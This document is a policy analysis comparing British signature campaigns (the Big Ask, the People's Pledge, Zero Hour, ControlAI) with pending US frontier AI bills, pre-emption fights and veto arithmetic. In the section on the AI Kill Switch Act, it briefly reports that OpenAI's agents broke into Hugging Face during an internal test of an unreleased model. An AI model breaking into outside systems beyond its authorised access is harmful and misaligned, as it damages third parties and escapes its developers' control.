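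Nearly all the successful amendments came from the government, while those from backbenchers and opposition members almost always failed. But many of the government's amendments were technical, and most of the substantive ones could be traced to pressure from Parliament. Usually, a member proposes a change, the minister promises to think about it, and the member withdraws the amendment. Some weeks later, the government introduces its own version, drafted by its own lawyers. The official record then shows a failed backbench amendment and a successful government one. Departments also change bills before introducing them, to avoid fights they expect to lose, and counts of amendments don't include those changes.

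Twelve bills are a small share of what Parliament passes, and tracing an amendment to an earlier demand doesn't prove that the demand caused it. Ministers might have made some of the changes anyway, for instance because industry had also asked for them. The main finding is still convincing because Russell and Gover interviewed officials and others who had worked on the bills.

This finding is less encouraging for frontier AI, because this kind of influence depends on a government bill that members can amend, and ministers hadn't introduced one on AI. Holmes, Sobel and the peers could therefore affect the law only through bills on other subjects. The most likely is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as ministers were considering further protections against AI alongside it in October 2026. If ministers add their own clause, it will be recorded as a government amendment, and Sobel's clause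 from March will still count as a failure.

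## How often, and how fast, have earlier parliamentary campaigns become law?

In their evaluation of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-author compared its 125 signatures in sixteen months with the results of eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed. Three of the eight also show how long it can take to get from signatures to a law. The Big Ask, which sought a climate change law, took three and a half years. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, took nearly five. Zero Hour has sought a further law on climate and nature for six years without getting one.

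### The Big Ask, 2005–08

In 2004 Bryony Worthington, a campaigner at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, noticed that Britain's carbon emissions had stopped falling, although ministers kept publishing strategies to cut them. She thought a single-year target was a poor test, because a government could hit it once and then let emissions rise again. She wanted legal limits on total emissions in each five-year period until 2050. *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, describes how her idea became a campaign. Childs helped organise it, so the account may be generous to Friends of the Earth, but it also covers what went wrong.

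Friends of the Earth wrote a two-page bill requiring emissions cuts of 3% a year, and three well-known MPs, one from each main party, introduced it in April 2005. A general election soon ended its chances. On 25 May the group launched the Big Ask campaign with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. Within seven weeks, more than 200 MPs had signed an early day motion supporting such a law. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said the law wasn't needed.

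Organisers found that about 200 postcards from constituents were usually enough to get an MP to sign, so local groups aimed for that number in as many constituencies as possible. By May 2006, 100,000 people had sent postcards and some 300 MPs had signed. By 1 September, 380 MPs had signed, well over half the Commons, but ministers still had not promised a bill.

That day David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, joined the group's director in calling for a climate change bill. The Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman also backed the bill. David Miliband, who had replaced Beckett, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". Six weeks later he announced that the government would legislate, and the Queen's Speech of 15 November 2006 included one. The motion finished with 412 signatures.

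Parliament took two more years over the details. The opposition parties and more than 200 Labour MPs wanted binding annual targets, The Independent reported, but Tony Blair's government offered five-yearly ones. MPs did get the 2050 target raised from a 60% cut to an 80% cut, and got emissions from aviation and shipping included. Friends of the Earth says on its website that the final bill met all three of its major demands, but Carter and Childs say that ministers never accepted annual targets in law, only an indicative range for each year. The Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to three, and it received royal assent in November 2008.

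### The People's Pledge, 2011–15

Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative who later signed the letter asking Andy Burnham to ban superintelligence, helped launch the People's Pledge in March 2011 with a Labour MP, a Green politician and a trade unionist (SourceWatch, *The People's Pledge*). Voters who signed the pledge promised to support only candidates who backed a referendum on EU membership (Hoskin, *Another call for an in/out referendum*).

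The published counts of MPs who signed up are hard to reconcile. LabourList (2012) reported 64 in January 2012, and an encyclopedia article on doc.surf gives 87 by "early 2012", but City AM's *Why both left and right must call for an EU referendum*, apparently written later that year, gave 81. lgonza uses the most favourable reading, 87 in about twelve months.

The campaign's influence is also uncertain. Daniel Hannan, a Conservative member of the European Parliament, called it one of the most successful pressure groups in British history, but he was involved in it. Cameron, by then prime minister, was under pressure from several sources. PoliticsHome's *Whatever happened to the 2011 Eurosceptic Rebels?* mentions the rise of the UK Independence Party, 22 small Conservative rebellions over Europe and a petition with more than 100,000 signatures. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied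 the party whip to vote for a referendum.

In January 2013 Cameron promised to hold a referendum on EU membership if the Conservatives won the next election. His coalition partners, the Liberal Democrats, would not support a government bill before the election. After the Conservatives won in May 2015, the People's Pledge counted 370 MPs in favour (Graham, 2015, *General Election 2015 Live Blog*). Of these, 330 were Conservatives, whose party had put the referendum in its manifesto. The referendum bill received royal assent in December 2015, seven months after the election and 57 months after the campaign began.

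### Zero Hour, since 2020

MPs first introduced Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill in September 2020. It is meant to make Britain meet its international climate and nature commitments. Zero Hour says members of the Big Ask campaign helped develop the bill, so some of the people behind that campaign were trying to repeat its success.

By January 2025 the campaign had about 250 parliamentary supporters, 90 of them Labour MPs, and a guaranteed five-hour debate on a bill sponsored by the Liberal Democrat Roz Savage. During the debate the Conservative Simon Hoare told the minister, Mary Creagh, that a vast number of her colleagues wanted "a generous response" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Creagh had signed the Big Ask's motion in 2005. MPs adjourned the debate without a decision. A later motion, signed by 106 MPs, welcomed the energy secretary's promise to work with the bill's supporters on its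 aims, "including via legislation" (UK Parliament).

The campaign then stopped growing. Zero Hour's *Our Supporters* listed 192 MPs and 54 peers in both March and August 2026, and by August the group was promoting a different bill, the "Nature + National Security Bill". Burnham had backed the earlier bill as mayor of Greater Manchester, according to Zero Hour's *Mobilise in your constituency*. He later became prime minister, but the campaign had still not produced an act by November 2026.

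### Does faster recruitment bring a faster law?

Dividing each campaign's signatures by the months it took to collect them gives a rough speed.

| Campaign | Signatures | Per month | MPs only, per month | Launch to royal assent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask | 412 in 18 months | 23 | 23 | 42 months |
| People's Pledge | 87 in about 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 | 57 months |
| Zero Hour | 246 in about 66 months | 3.7 | 2.9 | No act after 74 months |
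| ControlAI's statement | 125 in 16 months | 7.8 | 2.8 | No act after 24 months |

lgonza's comparison gives the Big Ask a duration of three and a half years, which would make its speed about ten signatures a month, not far ahead of ControlAI's. But MPs signed the motion in the first 18 months, and the rest of the time went on getting the bill through Parliament. The Big Ask was therefore about three times as fast as ControlAI. Counting only MPs, as the Big Ask did, makes the gap far wider, because ControlAI's list had 44 of them in May 2026. On that measure it is no faster than Zero Hour.

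Among the three older campaigns, the one that recruited supporters fastest got its law first, and the slowest still has no law. This is weak evidence that speed matters, since three campaigns would fall into that order by chance one time in six. Two older motions show that speed can mean little. MPs can sign an early day motion only during the session in which it is tabled, so the rate of signing is easy to estimate. *First Aid Training In Schools* (April 1999), which called on the government to put first aid in the national curriculum, had 261 signatures after withdrawals, or about 40 a month. *Warm Homes And Energy Conservation* (2000), which called for a bill to end fuel poverty, gained 387, or about 38 a month.

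The Warm Homes and Energy Conservation Act passed that same year. The Conservative MP David Amess had introduced it after drawing fifth place in the private members' lottery, which he attributed to good fortune (Hansard, 2000). First aid became a compulsory part of health education in September 2020, as a minister confirmed (Parallel Parliament, *First Aid*, 2020), 21 years after the motion.

The total number of supporters doesn't reliably predict whether a campaign will become law either. Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, and according to The Climate Coalition, the same number signed a letter asking Theresa May, then prime minister, for a net zero emissions target. Ministers set that target in June 2019 with a short order changing a percentage in the Climate Change Act. They didn't need a new act, and May wanted to set the target before she left office.

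### Applying the Big Ask's timetable to AI

The Big Ask took 18 months to get from its launch to the Queen's Speech and another 24 to reach royal assent, 42 months in all. ControlAI's campaign began in December 2024, according to lgonza. On the same timeline, it would reach a King's Speech in June 2026 and royal assent in June 2028.

| Stage | Big Ask | Months after launch | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
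| Bill promised in the monarch's speech | November 2006 | 18 | June 2026 |
| Draft bill published | March 2007 | 22 | October 2026 |
| Royal assent | November 2008 | 42 | June 2028 |

The AI campaign has already missed the first two dates. The King's Speech of May 2026 didn't mention AI, and the government had not published a draft bill by the end of November. If ministers first name a bill in the next King's Speech, which lawyers don't expect before late 2027, another 24 months would take it to late 2029. The next general election is due by August 2029, so the bill could easily run out of time before the election and then depend on whoever wins.

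The People's Pledge followed a similar timeline. Cameron made his promise 22 months after the campaign's launch, and royal assent came 35 months after that. Counting from December 2024, the same intervals would put a promise in October 2026 and royal assent in September 2029.

Labour promised binding regulation in June 2024, before ControlAI's campaign began, so arguably only the second interval should count. That interval lasted 24 months for the Big Ask, and 24 months from the King's Speech of July 2024 ended in July 2026. The two promises were also very different, since ministers named a bill in 2006 and published a draft four months later, but did neither in 2024.

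Even a government bill can stall. The Hillsborough Law, named after the 1989 football stadium disaster, is meant to make public officials tell the truth to inquiries. *Clive Efford's 132 Early Day Motions*, on Parallel Parliament, includes a May 2026 motion criticising the lack of progress since ministers postponed the bill's final Commons stages.

### Why the Big Ask got its law

Competition between party leaders seems to have mattered most. In 2005 over 200 signatures did not persuade Beckett, and by September 2006 even 380 had not secured a promise. Miliband then gave way within six weeks of Cameron's appearance, although few more MPs signed in that time. Other influences included constituents, who lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs around then, and growing media interest in climate change, but Miliband's private remark was about the other parties. Burnham has less reason to fear that a rival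 will promise more than he does on AI, because few Conservative MPs and none from Reform UK have backed ControlAI's statement.

For the People's Pledge, the decisive change came within the governing party. Conservative MPs wanted a referendum, their leader promised one, and an election then gave him a majority. The Labour MPs on ControlAI's list might have a similar effect if there were more of them or if they rebelled as the 81 Conservatives did. Zero Hour had far more Labour supporters in 2025, but the government let the debate on the campaign's bill run out of time.

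A draft bill helped the Big Ask because it gave ministers something specific to adopt. Miliband asked his adviser to assess the proposal and later recruited Worthington to help draft the government's version. But Zero Hour and ControlAI also have draft bills, and the People's Pledge succeeded without relying on one, so a draft seems useful but not decisive.

The Big Ask also had far more people behind it. Nearly 200,000 contacted their MPs, and the number of Friends of the Earth's local groups rose from about 185 to 224. The People's Pledge had about 128,000 voters, and Zero Hour reported 81,667 supporters in August 2026. ControlAI's mailing list had roughly 50,000 British subscribers in May, according to lgonza. A large membership gives MPs a reason to think about votes as well as arguments, but it doesn't guarantee a law, and Zero Hour has not won one.

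The last difference is what the law would cost and who would have to obey it. The Climate Change Act did not directly require households or companies to do anything. Friends of the Earth deliberately left open how the government should cut emissions, and avoided opposing nuclear power so as not to lose supporters. Labour had already adopted a target of a 60% cut by 2050 before the campaign started, so campaigners were at first asking it to make its own policy binding. The backers of the Warm Homes bill were equally careful. In *Warm Homes And Energy Conservation*, their motion from the session before the act passed, they assured MPs that the bill gave nobody power to enter private homes and relied on "persuasion and promotion".

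The three acts these campaigns won placed their main duties on ministers, who had to cut emissions, hold a referendum or produce a plan for warmer homes. A law on frontier AI would instead bind some of the world's richest companies, and ControlAI's draft includes harsh penalties. An act that only required ministers to report on AI risks would be closer to what earlier campaigns achieved, and probably quicker to pass, but it would not bind the companies.

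### Seven years to regulate the internet

The Online Safety Act is a better guide to how long it takes to regulate technology companies. It requires social networks, search engines and many other services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. Its timetable shows how slow the stages after a government promise can be, even when ministers want a law. It is little help in estimating how long campaigners need to win such a promise, because the government proposed this law itself.

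| Stage | Date | Months since the green paper |
|---|---|---|
| Green paper, an early consultation document | October 2017 | 0 |
| White paper, with firmer proposals | April 2019 | 18 |
| Draft bill | May 2021 | 43 |
| Bill introduced in the Commons | March 2022 | 53 |
| Royal assent | October 2023 | 72 |
| First duties on illegal content enforceable | March 2025 | 89 |
| Child safety duties enforceable | July 2025 | 93 |

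Four prime ministers held office between the green paper and royal assent. Ministers also spent a long time deciding whether companies should have to deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults, and eventually dropped most of that plan. In January 2023 a threatened rebellion by nearly 50 Conservative backbenchers led ministers to agree that managers who ignored certain child safety duties could go to prison.

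If the government opened a consultation on frontier AI in January 2027 and followed the Online Safety Act's timetable, the law would receive royal assent in January 2033 and first be enforced in June 2034. That is probably too pessimistic, because the Online Safety Act covers thousands of services and raised difficult questions about free speech, whereas a frontier AI law could apply to a handful of developers.

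The delay after royal assent is more likely to recur with an AI law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had to consult on codes of practice before it could enforce the first duties, which took 17 months, and an AI regulator would presumably have to do something similar. If the AI campaign kept pace with the Big Ask, its law would receive royal assent in June 2028 and the first duties would become enforceable around November 2029, but the campaign is already behind that schedule.

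### The campaigns nobody remembers

Two of the three main campaigns ended in a law, but this doesn't mean that a new campaign has a two-in-three chance. lgonza chose the eight comparators for variety, and describes them all as well known and relatively successful. Campaigns often become well known because they succeeded, so a sample like this leaves out most failures. The sample is also so small that adding one campaign that didn't lead to a law would cut the rate to half.

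The success rate for private members' bills is more reliable, because the Hansard Society also counted the bills that failed. A better way to study signature campaigns would be to take every motion above a certain number of signatures, pick out those that asked for a law, and check what happened to each. In PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now*, the political scientist Philip Cowley found 452 early day motions with more than 200 signatures between 1989 and 2019, but he didn't attempt this analysis.

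The ten largest motions give some idea of what such a search would find. Holden Bates (2026) lists them by number of signatures, not by how well known they are. Most were about matters such as elections in Sierra Leone, the BBC World Service or Post Office accounts, and the largest urged India and Pakistan to settle their differences peacefully. The list also includes the climate and warm homes motions, which did ask for a law and were followed by one. Another motion on the list, from 1991–92, was about first aid in schools and had 416 signatures, the same number Holden Bates gives for the climate motion. MPs had been pressing the issue for years by then. In Hansard (1990), a member complained that the rules were still voluntary even though 336 colleagues had backed his earlier motion on first aid cover in schools.

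The campaigns also asked politicians for different things. Signing an early day motion is routine. The average MP in Holden Bates's data signed 1,143 of them, and John McDonnell, who is on ControlAI's list, signed 17,504. Signing a statement about human extinction is more unusual, so the 44 MPs on ControlAI's list may be more committed than 44 MPs who sign a motion. But an easy request doesn't always attract more names. In the month that the People's Pledge began, a Democratic Unionist MP tabled a one-sentence motion for a referendum on EU membership, and only 12 MPs signed it (*Referendum On Eu Membership*, 2011).

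MPs also use these motions differently now. Cowley found that none had received more than 200 signatures since 2019, though he wasn't sure why. A campaign as popular as the Big Ask might therefore collect far fewer than 412 signatures today, so a lower total for an AI motion would not prove that MPs cared less about AI than their predecessors did about the climate.

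## What stands between bipartisan support and a law in the United States Congress?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have worked together on frontier AI since 2023, but by early December 2026 none of their bills to regulate its developers had become law. President Trump opposes binding rules. Many members of both parties also reject pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, and the most promising deal between the parties depended on it.

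### From the Senate forums to a bill

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with another Democrat and two Republicans. At the first, he asked technology executives, researchers and union leaders whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. The four senators published a "roadmap" in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI. The roadmap left regulation to the Senate's committees, and that Congress ended without passing a law on frontier models.

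In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for regulating AI. It called for an independent body to license developers of powerful models, and for people harmed by AI to be able to sue. They never turned the framework into a single bill. Two years later they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under it, the Energy Department would test advanced systems, and a developer that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

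The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, favours light regulation. Its two sponsors could not make him take it up. By December 2026 other proposals had overtaken it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three "serious frontier AI bills" in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and this bill was not among them.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The largest bipartisan majority on AI so far came together to stop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans had put into a tax and spending bill in 2025. The bill was moving under reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Regulation doesn't normally qualify for it, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for broadband.

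Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, did the most to build the majority against the moratorium. Her state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she first negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted such laws. A day later she abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

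Blackburn had help from outside the Senate, including a letter from 40 state attorneys general and another from 17 Republican governors. Governors who wanted to keep their powers, musicians, child safety groups and Democrats who wanted stricter rules could all support the same deletion without agreeing on what a state AI law should contain.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so the Democrats needed only four Republican votes to delete it. Once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, other Republicans had little reason to defend an unpopular clause, and even Cruz voted to delete it. The vote is therefore poor evidence that 99 senators would support regulating AI companies.

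Opponents can keep existing law in place by defeating a bill at any stage from committee to the president's desk, so supporters have to win at every stage with a text they can agree on. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, apparently three short of the 60 needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

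### Trading state laws for federal ones

In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to pass pre-emption, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, as saying that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

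In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Butler's group replied that the commission had no authority to override state law either. A federal statute would be much harder to challenge, and the White House had asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

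Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who was alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Their June 2026 draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both parts would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

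Many people thought the draft's three-year freeze on state laws was too much to concede. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' own AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was wary of any strict requirements on companies.

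Obernolte and Trahan had narrowed the pre-emption by the time they introduced the FRONTIER Act that July. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the narrower clause would still remove much of what the states had done.

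On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protected people less than it did. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by early December.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one standard for all 50 states. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes even a three-year freeze, and told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

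With a floor, somebody also has to decide whether a state's law is "more protective" if it requires tougher audits than Congress does but allows more time to report incidents. Presumably the courts would decide, and companies might wait years for an answer.

Dropping pre-emption changes who might vote for a bill. Republicans who wanted uniform rules have less reason to support it, and so do some Democrats. The Democrat Scott Peters praised the original bill for its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But Republicans who want to protect their states' powers can more easily support a federal floor, which states can exceed. The White House helped to kill Fiefia's AI bill in February 2026 with a letter that called it "unfixable". Four months later he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by more than two to one, according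 to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AI may not have decided that race, but defying the White House on it evidently didn't stop him from winning.

### The bills on the table in December 2026

Three bills would regulate frontier AI through the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". A fourth bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and create a new department to enforce the ban.

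| Bill | Regulator | Who tests models | Power to block | Licence before release? | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can stop a release | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Yes | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
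| FRONTIER Act (being revised) | Commerce Department | Independent organisations | Secretary can suspend or restrict development | No | Trahan; Obernolte undecided |
| Superintelligence ban (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | New Department of AI | Left to the new department's rules | Pause on advanced development, permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes, after the pause | Sanders, an independent, and Democrats |

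Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full draft about two weeks later. The act would require government evaluators to test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The earlier test matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies had not yet released. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

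The draft's strongest provisions cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. They would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

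Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three Commerce Department bills, said her bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but the bill's main weakness is that most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in June 2027, those measures would take effect in December 2028, a month before he leaves office.

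Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce a full licensing system. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could impose it on all of them. A month later, he told a technology conference that he distrusted voluntary promises because there was "too much of a collective action problem", meaning that a company that slows down for safety falls behind one that doesn't (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

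The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced, it had three tiers. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish information and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill. The third tier covered "very large" developers. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and make companies disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement.

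A smaller bipartisan bill may have a better chance. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

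Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposes licensing AI companies as well as their riskiest systems. Under her framework, which she hasn't introduced as a bill, any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve a charter, renewable every ten years (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Congress can't pass one AI bill, so it would struggle to vote on each company separately.

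Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government much weaker power to block models. Under the draft, which Politico published in October, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident had yet done that much harm. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a proposal closer to the congressional bills, with independent tests and government authority to block unsafe models.

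### Objections to the ban

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the new department had a full staff and had written its safety rules. Read literally, the pause might stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault. But it would also give even a hostile president a reason to staff the department, since companies couldn't resume this work until he did.

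The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the permanent ban would cover AI that already exists. The ban forbids any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Supporters may well want to stop those models too, but in that case "superintelligence ban" is a misleading name for the bill. The criminal penalties also cover reckless conduct, so a researcher could go to prison without intending to build a forbidden system.

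Others fear losing to China. Amodei said pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Casar answered, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". His reply restates the danger but doesn't explain how an American law would restrain a Chinese laboratory.

Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against unchecked recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. The skinny bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, because the present bill uses the term once without defining it. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities and its rules on human oversight are a possible model.

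### What the midterms changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. Their House majority was at least 259 to 173 on 1 December, with three seats not yet in either total. The Democratic totals include independents who sit with the party. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| From January 2027 | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
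|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

To override a veto, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. The Senate is the harder chamber, because 11 is a quarter of its Republicans, whereas 31 is about 18% of those in the House. If the Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 Republicans there. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed in that chamber by one.

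Winning over four Republican senators looks possible. Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy are the most likely to join, though wanting action on AI is different from supporting a particular Democratic bill. Winning over eleven would probably require a weaker bill or another frightening incident. Democrats could in theory abolish the 60-vote rule by majority vote, but the president could still veto the bill.

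The election gave members of Congress a reason to try to pass a law. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll combined the two subjects, so it counted a voter angry about electricity bills the same as one who fears superintelligence. Its result also fits Wiblin's view that AI wasn't among the top three issues, since voters can say several things mattered. Hendrix cites better evidence about Republicans, an Annenberg survey from earlier in the year in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

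### The White House's alternative

In September 2026, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, though it includes measures on national security risks. He offered companies an accord instead of a law, and on 29 September he signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

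No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". In early December the White House's "Super Intelligence Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside safety auditors. A company that misses the deadline will break a promise to the president but won't break the law. Companies may still hesitate to miss it, because the federal government is a large customer and can make trouble for them in other ways. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This suggests that companies are seeking official approval in practice, even though an executive order says they need no licence.

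The accord could make a law easier or harder to pass. If every large developer has an auditor by January, companies will find it harder to claim that compulsory audits are impractical. But Republicans who don't want to defy Trump can point to the auditors as proof that no law is needed. Much will depend on whether the auditors can publish what they find, and on what happens when a company ignores them.

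### Ways round a veto

Some measures may have enough support to override a veto, or to dissuade Trump from issuing one. Wiblin thinks 70 or more senators might support requiring companies to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from Chinese theft. Stricter controls on chip exports also have broad support. These measures would make models harder to steal, but they would not make building them safer.

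More contentious measures can go into a must-pass bill, such as the defence bill or the bills that fund the government. A president must sign or veto a bill as a whole, so rejecting one AI clause would mean rejecting the defence budget too. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. Members who wouldn't have challenged him over technology alone did so to protect the defence budget.

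Party leaders and committee chairs negotiate the contents of must-pass bills, and any of them may remove a clause that endangers the whole bill. A short provision, such as a duty to report incidents, is easier to attach than a licensing system. Wiblin's first choice is money for CAISI. The June draft would have given it $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget. Money would let CAISI hire more testers but wouldn't give it the power to enter a company.

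Democrats can also act without passing legislation. Once they control the committees in January, they can summon executives, demand documents and make witnesses answer under oath. Senators can hold up nominees for posts that deal with AI. Hearings would be particularly useful for learning what companies know about their unreleased models, because federal law doesn't require companies to disclose it.

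All three Commerce Department bills would give the power to block a model to an official who serves under the president. If Congress passed one over Trump's veto, his commerce secretary might never use that power. Duties that apply directly to companies, such as incident reporting, depend less on the administration's support, although someone still has to impose the fines.

### Which committee owns AI?

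A bill first has to get out of committee. The FRONTIER Act is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the kill switch bill is in Homeland Security, and the superintelligence ban is in Oversight and Government Reform. The bills cover roughly the same companies but are in different committees partly because each puts a different department in charge.

Each committee chair has reasons to keep AI legislation in their own committee. The committee that writes the first AI law will probably also oversee the regulator, and its members will get the attention. Splitting a bill, as Obernolte and Trahan did, lets each committee work on its own part, but someone then has to recombine the parts. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, but by the end of November his co-author was rewriting it.

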